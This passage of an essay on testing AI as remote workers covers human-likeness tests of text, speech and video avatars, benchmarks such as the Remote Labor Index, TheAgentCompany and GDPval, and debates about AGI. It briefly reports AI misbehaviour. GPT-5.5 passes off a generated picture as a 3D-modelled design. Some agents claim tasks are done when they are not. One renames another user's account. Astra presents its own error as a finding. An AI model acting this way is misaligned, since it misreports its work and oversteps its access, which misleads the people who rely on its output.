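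In the three-party design, the judge has to choose one of two candidates, so an AI that is indistinguishable from a person will win half the time. This gives the test a natural pass mark. A test with one candidate has no such mark, because judges may be generally trusting or suspicious. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), each participant talked to either a person or an AI for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, which is more than half but less than the 67 per cent for real people. Despite the study's title, this difference was statistically significant. In a second group, of undergraduates, the rate for real people was 71 per cent.

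Speech is harder for AI. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 volunteers recorded short conversations with nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and guessed whether one of the speakers was human. Across 2,968 judgements, players took the AI systems for human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

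The systems failed even though the test conditions helped them. The researchers evened out the pauses in the recordings, which hid slow replies, and excluded many human conversations with interruptions because most of the systems couldn't imitate interruptions. They also discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was. The players could only listen, so they couldn't ask revealing questions.

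People recognized the systems mostly by how they spoke. The systems' logic and memory of the conversation were close to human level, but their rhythm was too regular, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. Poor voice quality can't be the whole explanation, because synthetic voices reading scripts of human-like conversations fooled more people than most of the systems did. The players made their judgements by September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They suggest that an AI can follow a conversation well and still sound like a machine, which might not matter to an employer.

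### Conversation on video

In the *DeepSpeak-Agentic* experiment, Barrington and colleagues connected 200 paid volunteers to AI avatars for video calls averaging about 11 minutes. Some conversations were casual, while others involved professional discussion, planning or creative work. The volunteers didn't know they would meet an AI, and the avatars had instructions to pass as human. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and two (1 per cent) said they had never realised.

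Those percentages probably overstate how quickly people noticed. The researchers asked the volunteers how long it had taken them to realise they were talking to an AI, so the volunteers learned from the question that they had been. Few people like to admit that a machine fooled them for 11 minutes, and it is easy to believe afterwards that you suspected it from the start. Since every call was with an AI, the experiment also can't show how often people would have mistaken a real person for one.

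The volunteers most often mentioned unnatural movement, followed by the voice and facial expressions. Some said the avatar seemed too perfect. Slow replies made up only 6.6 per cent of the cues, although the average delay was nearly four seconds. The avatars also spoke 46 per cent more words than the volunteers in about the same speaking time, with few of the hesitations of normal speech.

Some of the mistakes would matter at work whether or not anyone took the avatars for human. The avatars could say they wanted to end a call but had no way to hang up, so the goodbyes dragged on. One told the volunteer to stay on the line and invented a code for claiming payment. Two suddenly switched languages, one to Spanish and one to German.

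Software was less reliable than people at spotting the avatars. The best detector of AI-written text had an equal error rate of 8 per cent on HeyGen's avatars, meaning it could be set to miss 8 per cent of AIs while wrongly flagging 8 per cent of humans. On Tavus's avatars, its rate was 23 per cent. The best audio detector's rate was also 23 per cent, and the best video detector's was 33 per cent. Even with an 8 per cent error rate, if one caller in 100 were an AI, only about one in ten of the callers flagged would be an AI.

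### What 26 out of 54 means

Griffin was much more convincing than the earlier avatars. According to Antipov, Tavus recruited people in the United States and Europe through an independent research platform and told them they would spend a minute talking to another participant about their plans for the year. They actually talked to Griffin-Lite. Afterwards they summarised what their partner had said and rated how natural the conversation felt. Tavus waited until the end of the survey to ask whether they had thought the partner might be an AI. Of the 54 participants, 26 took it for a person.

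This question is less leading than the one in *DeepSpeak-Agentic*, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Tavus also ran a similar test on its previous, chained system, and only one of 41 people took it for human. That system uses the fast components described earlier, so the result is further evidence that quick replies alone don't make an avatar convincing.

The people Griffin fooled were on average 79 per cent confident in their answer, and the others 81 per cent, so confidence was almost useless for telling who was right. More than half of the participants (at least 28) said it hadn't occurred to them during the call that Griffin might be an AI. Since only 26 took Griffin for human, at least two of them must have changed their minds when the survey raised the question.

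With so few participants, chance could have changed the result considerably. The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 54), or about 6.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, or roughly 35 to 61 per cent. For the older system, an exact method suited to such small counts gives an interval with an upper limit of about 13 per cent, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

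Tavus calls the result the first pass of a "real-time, video Turing test". To support that claim, the company would need to know how often participants judge a real person to be human in the same one-minute call. Antipov reports a comparison with an older avatar, which shows progress but not how close Griffin is to a person.

Suppose participants judged real people to be human 95 per cent of the time. If half their calls were with people and half with Griffin, they would identify 73 per cent of their partners correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If the rate for real people were 67 per cent, as in the text test with GPT-4, participants would be right only 59 per cent of the time. With 54 people in each group, the difference between the human rate and Griffin's would then be borderline statistically significant. Griffin would be indistinguishable from a person only if the human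 rate were about 48 per cent, the same as Griffin's.

The true human rate is probably closer to 95 per cent. Judges in the text tests knew that they might be talking to a machine, so they were suspicious of everyone. Tavus's participants expected to meet another participant and had little reason to doubt a real one. If the human rate is that high, Griffin is still easy to tell from a person on average, even though it fools a lot of people. A larger study could settle the matter, but Tavus might need as many as 770 people in each group to measure the difference to within five percentage points.

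Alvy (2026), in *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing*, also wants to see the full method and a test by a neutral team, but notes that people tend to change the rules whenever a machine is about to pass. That complaint is reasonable for some objections to Griffin, such as the demand that it show "real" understanding. It doesn't apply to the request for a human rate, because Turing's own pass rule compared the machine with a man playing the same game.

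### Longer calls, warned judges and shared screens

A minute is also much shorter than most meetings. If Griffin lost the same share of its remaining believers every minute, fewer than one person in 1,000 would still be fooled after ten minutes (0.48^10). If everyone who believed in it after the first minute continued to, the figure would stay at 48 per cent. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. Most of the participants who became suspicious did so in the first 20 seconds, which suggests the losses would slow, but a longer call gives an avatar more chances to make a strange movement or contradict itself.

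In *DeepSpeak-Agentic*, nine of the 200 volunteers reported that they still hadn't recognised the AI after a minute, and seven of those nine said they did so later in the call. This is weak evidence, because nine people is a tiny sample and the avatars were much less convincing than Griffin, but it is a reason not to assume that a system that passes for human in the first minute would do so for a whole meeting.

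Warning people that they might meet an AI would probably lower Griffin's score, but Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI and still judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people. Experience matters too, since in the speech test the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. A warning also makes people doubt real humans, so a tester who adds one would have to measure the human rate again.

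Judges who have been warned can also set traps. In Tavus's demonstration, according to Alvy, Griffin handles a request to show a thumb and comments unprompted on an ugly sweater. Those reactions are impressive for a live system, but a company chooses what its demonstration shows, and a determined judge could keep trying new things until something failed.

Shared work on a screen is even harder, and more relevant to an office. If the manager points at a cell and asks, "Why is this one so high?", the AI has to look at the screen to know what she means. Mazumdar and colleagues found that current systems could use the video to answer direct questions about what was visible, but mostly ignored it when nobody mentioned it. In ordinary meetings, people often switch to another tab and keep talking without mentioning it, assuming that everyone has noticed.

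The AI also has to be right about the spreadsheet. Griffin could do well in a one-minute chat about plans for the year without any specific knowledge, because such a chat has almost no wrong answers. But an explanation of the March total can be wrong, and a warm, attentive manner could make a wrong explanation more persuasive.

### From seeming human to being useful

Passing for human may be the wrong thing to measure when testing avatars for remote work. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that people should always be able to tell an avatar from a real person. He expects avatars that pass for human to help scammers, exploit lonely people and make it harder to trust anything. Tavus acknowledges the risk of deception and, according to Antipov, plans to add a clear disclosure that Griffin is an AI before releasing it more widely.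 With that disclosure, the share of people who take Griffin for human should fall close to zero, but Griffin would be just as good at listening, taking turns and answering questions.

Seth's objection is strong against deception, but it doesn't apply to avatars that people know to be AI. A well-timed nod helps a conversation whether it comes from a person or an AI, and some of the skills that make Griffin convincing are those of a good listener. An accounts clerk's work, however, doesn't require a face, and Ng's test doesn't use a webcam.

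Companies already sell avatars as colleagues. Tavus says its agents can join a Google Meet call on camera, take notes, show a customer how a product works, or run a team's daily meeting. Its customer Qualified reports that a sales agent built on Tavus's platform had twice as many conversations and booked six times as many meetings with suitable buyers. These results don't show how much the avatar's face contributed, since an agent available at any hour would probably book more meetings even by text.

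The experiments above measure how people perceive an AI in conversation with one person at a time. A system that does well one to one could still fail in a team meeting. When two people talk, a silence after a question usually means it is the other person's turn, but in a meeting of five, most questions are for someone else, and an AI that answered all of them would be disruptive. The AI has to work out who is being addressed, remember who promised what, and sometimes interrupt when a colleague gives the wrong figure.

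A tester could measure presence by how well the AI takes part in a meeting, rather than by whether anyone thought it was human. For example, the AI might join a 15-minute call as an accounts assistant, with three actors playing a manager, a buyer and a warehouse supervisor. The manager shares a spreadsheet and asks why the total has changed. The buyer quotes an out-of-date order, which the AI should correct, and the supervisor is asked two questions that the AI should not answer. Graders would check whether the meeting reached the right figure, how often the AI spoke out of turn, and whether it later did what it had agreed to do.

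The tester could run the same meeting with human assistants, with an AI on camera, and with the same AI using only its voice. Comparing the AI with the humans would show whether it could do this part of the job, and comparing the two versions of the AI would show what the face adds. If the voice-only version did just as well, an employer could leave the camera off.

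## Testing complete jobs

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the model completed 78.7 per cent of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, more than the students who set the human baseline. In GDPval, a test of professional documents, experts rated GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than a professional's in 84.9 per cent of comparisons. But judges accepted only 6.3 per cent of the model's attempts at real freelance projects.

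Tests of computer control and conversation leave out much of a job. The accounts clerk has to learn how the firm handles disputed invoices, decide whether the supplier or the month-end report comes first, find the colleague who knows why there are two versions of the order, and send the supplier an answer that settles the matter. These duties are also connected. If the clerk promises on a call to resend an invoice, someone has to resend it. Desktop tests start after someone has chosen the task, and conversation tests stop when the call ends, so an agent could pass both without ever resending an invoice it had promised to resend.

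A company called Turing built CompanyBench, a benchmark based on real businesses, and found that models often worked out the right number, reported it and stopped. The instructions also required a Slack message or an update to Jira, a program for tracking tasks. The models skipped this step, so the colleagues who needed the analysis would never have seen it.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI can deliver a whole piece of commissioned work. It has 240 projects, and freelancers had already done nearly all of them for pay. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

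In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest automation rate, at 15.8 per cent (38 projects). Claude Opus 4.8 had 8.3 per cent. These figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported an interim top score of 16.1 per cent. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best public model would probably score higher now.

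Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They left out categories that involve physical labour, such as local photography, and those that take a long time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work that judges couldn't easily examine in a web browser. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 jobs, and bought samples of their past work. They removed projects that were incomplete or needed contact with other people and added some from outside Upwork, for a total of 240.

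Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few are much larger, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Three people judge each attempt, and the majority verdict counts. They read the brief, open the AI's files alongside the professional's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

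In the first round, the judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. Almost all of the work failed, so even two judges who each accepted a random 3 per cent of it would agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers checked every success again, so there are probably few false passes. But the judges spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, and may sometimes have rejected work that a client would have accepted.

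The human standard is also demanding. The professional scores 100 per cent by definition, because the comparison is with that person's own finished work. A second freelancer given the same brief and no chance to question the client would presumably fail some of the projects too. The AI also can't revise its work after feedback from the client. A real client could ask for a larger logo and get a new version within the hour, so RLI may understate how useful these systems are to people willing to work with them.

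#### Progress since October 2025

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Nearly half of the work that agents submitted in that round was of poor quality, and more than a third was incomplete. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

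Some of the improvement since then comes from better conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend up to $30 on a project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. An employer could use a reviewing agent too, so this is a fair way to test what AI can do. But because the models and the conditions changed together, the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent doesn't show how much each contributed.

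Accepted projects were still expensive. Each would have cost about $950 if every project had used Fable 5's full $150 limit, compared with an average price of $633 for the human work. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished below the limit.

Unlike in OSWorld 2.0, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken a person longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a short piece of music. Forecasters who extrapolate from the length of programming tasks will therefore have trouble predicting RLI scores.

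#### A redesigned bathroom

One client wanted plans for a home with a redesigned bathroom and supplied a scanned cadastral plan (an official drawing of a property), photographs and measurements. The job required a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom. A designer normally makes such pictures by building a 3D model of the room, adding materials such as tile and glass, and having software calculate how it would look.

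GPT-5.5 built a 3D model, but the model was a misshapen block with no materials on it. GPT-5.5 then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the result. A builder couldn't rely on this picture because it isn't tied to the measurements, so a bath that fits in it might not fit in the room.

Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety thought a client still wouldn't accept its work as finished.

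Anyone who looked only at GPT-5.5's picture would probably have accepted it. The centre had built an AI judge, hoping to replace its human judges, and adjusted it until its results matched theirs on older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as the human judges did. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may still be useful for tracking progress. But a judge can only catch the fake by opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting the room, and AI judges are weak at the same computer skills as the agents they mark. This is a reason to be cautious about any high score from a language model judge.

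#### How much of remote work RLI covers

The 15.8 per cent score applies to the projects in RLI, not to remote work as a whole. RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many of its projects are in design, video, audio and 3D modelling, which few office workers do. In the first round, the agents' few successes included sound effects, logos and written reports, and they often failed in areas such as architecture and game development. RLI also excludes work that requires a team or regular contact with a client, such as project management and tutoring, so an AI could score 100 per cent and still work poorly with colleagues or clients.

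RLI does not require the graphical interface either. In the first round, GPT-5 completed four projects using typed commands and two using the screen. These numbers are too small to show which method is better.

### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests some of the teamwork that RLI leaves out. It simulates a small software company and gives agents 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, human resources and administration. The agent has a web browser, a code editor and a terminal, and uses the company's internal websites for code, documents, task tracking and chat. Its colleagues are language models, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. In one finance task, the agent has to work out that David Wong is the right finance director to ask about an ambiguous point.

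Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. Short programs check most of them, and a language model judges the rest. The main score is binary completion, as in OSWorld 2.0. Xu and colleagues also give a partial score, but they calculate it differently:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 if the task is complete

An agent that earns eight of ten points therefore scores 0.4 rather than 0.8, and one that earns all ten scores 1. The last two points add more to the score than the first eight, which is reasonable for an employer who can't use an almost finished report.

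The best agent in the first round ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24 per cent of the tasks, according to the podcast *The Agent Company Benchmark*. In a later version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 per cent, with a partial score of 39.3 per cent, at an average cost of about $4 per task. Those scores imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't complete.

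These results are old. OpenTrain's *TheAgentCompany* reports that the project's results archive didn't change between November 2025 and May 2026. The simulated workdays of Barres and colleagues are better evidence for current models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2 per cent of those tasks on a single run. The two sets of tasks are different, so this doesn't show that performance has doubled, but 30 per cent is almost certainly too low an estimate of what agents can now do among simulated colleagues.

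The failures are still informative because they involve skills that desktop tests rarely measure. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed on the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's.

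Agents also did worse on finance and administration than on programming, although programming jobs usually require more training. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers have concentrated on programming, which well-known benchmarks measure, and because there is a huge amount of public code to train on, while companies keep their expense forms and internal spreadsheets private. If this is right, progress in programming is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the accounts clerk's job.

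The simulation has limits. The researchers and their collaborators wrote the tasks, partly from their own experience, and chose ones with clear goals that a program could check. They didn't have the resources to measure how well people would do on them. A language model playing a colleague has no deadlines and doesn't get annoyed by repeated questions, so an agent that does well with simulated colleagues might still be tiresome for people to work with.

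### Judging the finished file

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more office occupations than either test. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their work into 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. An expert needs an average of seven hours per task. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's file with the professional's without knowing which is which.

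Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with experts judging its file as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 80.3 per cent.

Progress since then is less clear. OpenAI didn't include GDPval in its table of results for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own adapted version and rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Elo, a rating system from chess. That gap means Astra would win about 44 per cent of comparisons with the older model. Astra also took only about half as many steps on each task. But it was about 90 points ahead on another of the company's tests, which involves projects lasting several weeks and thousands of source files. A model can evidently get better at long projects while getting slightly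 worse at producing a single polished file.

#### Why GPT-5.5 did so much better on GDPval than on RLI

Part of the difference is the type of work, since language models are much better at reports and spreadsheets than at 3D bathroom designs. The standards also differ. In GDPval, the AI only has to produce a file that an expert judges to be as good as or better than one professional's, and two human graders gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. Graders ranked Opus 4.1 first largely because of its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.

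GDPval also removes much of the work that comes before producing the file. To turn the accounts clerk's problem into a GDPval task, a tester would give the model the payments spreadsheet and both versions of the order, and ask for a memo explaining the difference. A strong model would probably write an excellent memo. But the clerk first had to find the two versions, and then find someone who knew which was right.

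Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and their instructions supply the full context. Performance fell when they cut some of that context in a separate experiment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on GDPval, RLI and a third benchmark to go with greater usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

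A finished file also shows little about how its author used the computer, since a model can produce a spreadsheet entirely in code. GDPval is therefore almost useless for judging whether an agent could operate the clerk's purchasing portal. The test leaves out the live side of remote work too, because nobody interrupts the model, changes the request or asks about the result.

| | Remote Labor Index | TheAgentCompany | GDPval |
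|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Real freelance projects | Simulated company | Tasks based on professionals' real work |
| Graphical interface needed | No, but design software helps | Partly; many tasks use websites | No |
| Live people involved | No | No; language models play colleagues | No |
| Length | Median 11.5 hours for a person | About 27 steps for the best agent | Average seven hours for a person |
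| Who judges | Three trained people | Programs and a language model | Experts in the occupation |

None of these tests puts the agent in contact with a live person. OSWorld 2.0 relies more on the graphical interface, but it also simulates its users. Ng's test has apparently never taken place.

### Agents in real organisations

Agents in real workplaces deal with live people, though much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* describes a Slack agent at OpenAI that handles low-risk requests for speakers without human help. To judge whether the agent does this well, an outsider would need to know how many requests it gets wrong, who notices, and how much time staff spend on the ones it passes on. An outsider would also need to know whether the video sales agent at Qualified told buyers the truth about the product, since the extra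 meetings it produced are worth having only if it did.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work and published the failures. Early in 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test of six models on five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. The models were held to the standards Epoch uses for its staff.

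Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. But Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. This error is more worrying than bad formatting because it would mislead a reader who trusted the report.

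In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, whereas a human designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at programming and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up an unwritten style.

The 65 per cent average excludes a basic charting task that Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what models can't yet do. But if testers drop each task once AI can do it well, the average could stay at 65 per cent for years while people do less and less of the work.

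Epoch AI is also an unusual employer, with a small staff of researchers who write about AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of occupations. It uses more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based tasks. AI's abilities had improved gradually across many kinds of work at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in particular areas. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's expectation that a drop-in worker would bring its economic gains fairly suddenly. However, the study covers separate text-based tasks, while Aschenbrenner's argument was about what happens when one system can do all the parts of a job together.

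#### The cost of supervision

Whether a partly reliable agent is worth having depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed an arrangement in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes a person H hours, checking takes R hours, and the agent's work is acceptable with probability p. If the expert tries the agent once, the expected human time is

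R + (1 − p) × H

The agent saves time only if checking its work (R) takes less time than its chance of success (p) multiplied by the hours a person would need to do the job (H). The median RLI project takes a person 11.5 hours, and Fable 5's chance of success is about 0.158, so checking has to take less than 1.8 hours. If checking takes one hour, the agent saves about 50 minutes on average, before counting what the agent costs.

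The numbers are much better for a simple chart. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to make the chart and one minute to check it, and the agent gets it right 80 per cent of the time. The expected human time is then seven minutes, a saving of more than three-quarters.

The formula assumes that the checker notices every error and that failed work is worthless. People can often fix an agent's mistakes faster than they could redo the work, which makes the agent more useful than the formula suggests. But they also miss errors, such as a bathroom picture that has nothing to do with the room, and one missed error could outweigh what the agent had saved on dozens of charts.

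An employer can't safely stop checking an agent's work after a few good results. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once on 91.3 per cent of the general tasks, but all three times on only 75.2 per cent. For its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the figures were 80.8 and 70.8 per cent. The newer model is more reliable overall, but it was also inconsistent on more tasks (16.1 per cent, up from 10.0).

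## What a pass or a failure shows about general capability

If an agent passed the two-week accounts test with no hidden help, that would show that it can do one job. How strongly the pass would also indicate near-general capability depends on how easily a narrower system could have passed and how easily a near-general one could have failed.

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. After a pass, the odds that the system is near-general are the earlier odds multiplied by

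P(pass | near-general) ÷ P(pass | narrower)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is near-general, and that a near-general system would pass 90 per cent of the time. If a narrower system would pass 30 per cent of the time, a near-general one is three times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the probability that the system is near-general to 25 per cent. If a narrower system would pass only 3 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 77 per cent.

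A failure on the harder test would lower the probability that the system is near-general to about 1 per cent. But if a near-general system would fail half the time for irrelevant reasons, such as an unconvincing avatar, a failure would lower the probability only to about 5 per cent.

### Brockman's claim and ARC Prize's reply

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman said that computer use could mark the start of the "AGI era". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had been thinking since he started at OpenAI in 2015 about an AI that uses a computer as a person does. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

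Brockman's reasoning resembles the argument from a common interface. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), he says that the bottleneck had been people writing connectors, the custom links between an AI and each program. Astra can work without connectors, which is a good reason to expect it to reach more software than earlier models but a weaker reason to call it AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and missing connectors are only one of the obstacles to AI doing that work.

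ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, was more reserved, even though Astra had just beaten people at its newest test, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3, players enter an unfamiliar game without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games before the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the harness that preserved its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

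ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, whereas a workplace is much messier. ARC Prize had also said when it released the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard in response to the result. By late November, models from three companies had scored above 97 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

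Brockman emphasises computer use, which lets the clerk operate the purchasing portal, while ARC Prize emphasises learning unfamiliar rules, which lets the clerk work out how the portal behaves. Astra is strong evidence of progress on both, but an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't involve colleagues or company policy, or require the player to remember it the following week.

### Could a narrower system pass?

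A pass is good evidence of general capability only if the work is secret, as Ng proposed, and varied. If a judge draws jobs at random from a long list, developers have to prepare for the whole list, and a system that can do everything on it is no longer narrow. A system that can do only 30 per cent of remote jobs would pass one randomly drawn job 30 per cent of the time, but five in a row only about once in 400 attempts (0.3^5).

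Even a perfect record on a few jobs leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a system passed ten jobs out of ten, a tester could be 95 per cent confident only that it could do at least 74 per cent of the jobs on the list (0.05^(1/10)). To conclude with the same confidence that it could do at least 95 per cent of them, the tester would need to see 59 passes in a row.

Unfamiliar software is also a better test of understanding than it may seem. Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, argues in *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025) that the screen shows only part of a hidden program, which includes the company's rules and the conditions under which each action works. For example, the clerk's portal might refuse, without explanation, to reopen an order after the month has closed. An agent that clicks accurately would still have to infer the rule.

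There are still several ways in which a pass could mislead.

#### Coached tasks

Developers can coach a model for office work in general without knowing which job a judge will choose. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as browsing the web or making financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that this presents a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon, because the coaching is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and AGI isn't close if they won't. He points out that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use.

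Even if every copy of a model could learn Excel separately, it is cheaper to train the model on it once. Patel accepts this for common tools, but his stronger point is about knowledge that exists in only one workplace. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training process around the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

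A tester can check for this by including something that exists nowhere else, such as the purchasing portal that the organisers write for the accounts test. Coaching might help an agent learn the portal faster, but the agent would still have to learn it.

#### Heavy set-up

Engineers might also do part of the work themselves by building an elaborate harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this complaint and compares Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores. TechRepublic mentions an even larger gap for Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30 per cent by itself and 100 per cent after Nvidia added memory and tools.

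According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Set-up undermines a pass mainly when engineers have to repeat it for every job, because the system is then no more general than Watson was. Astra's harness, by contrast, would be useful in almost any job.

#### No physical skill

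The test involves only remote work, so a pass can't show that an AI could help a roofer with physical tasks. This is a problem for people who think AGI should include manual work, but the definition of near-general capability excludes it.

The boundary between remote and physical work is unclear because operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. Patel notes that people can learn to control today's robots remotely with very little training, and concludes that a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. If he is right, a system that could do any remote job could also do some physical work.

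Automation may start with simple tasks. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is still 2040.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

A two-week test can't show whether an agent would keep improving over six months, as a good employee does. Patel's main objection in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) was that language models don't improve this way. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which he thought was impressive, but they didn't get better with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience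 liked.

Users can give a model more detailed instructions, but Patel thought this was a poor substitute for practice. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner.

Models learned within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few bad paragraphs himself, the model's suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

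He was also sceptical about computer use. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told him that they expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. A user would be able to say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search emails and Amazon orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel doubted this for three reasons:

- An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, which makes training slow and expensive.
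- Developers have no huge collection of recorded computer use to train on, as they had for text.
- Even simple ideas take years to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason through mathematics and coding problems.

He estimated a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, and a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person.

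#### How the argument looks at the end of 2026

Douglas and Bricken's deadline is now less than a month away. The best published agent on OSWorld 2.0 completes about 42 per cent of the tasks, most of which are shorter than a small business's tax return. It would be a considerable risk to have an agent do your taxes and not check the result, so Patel seems to have been right about reliability.

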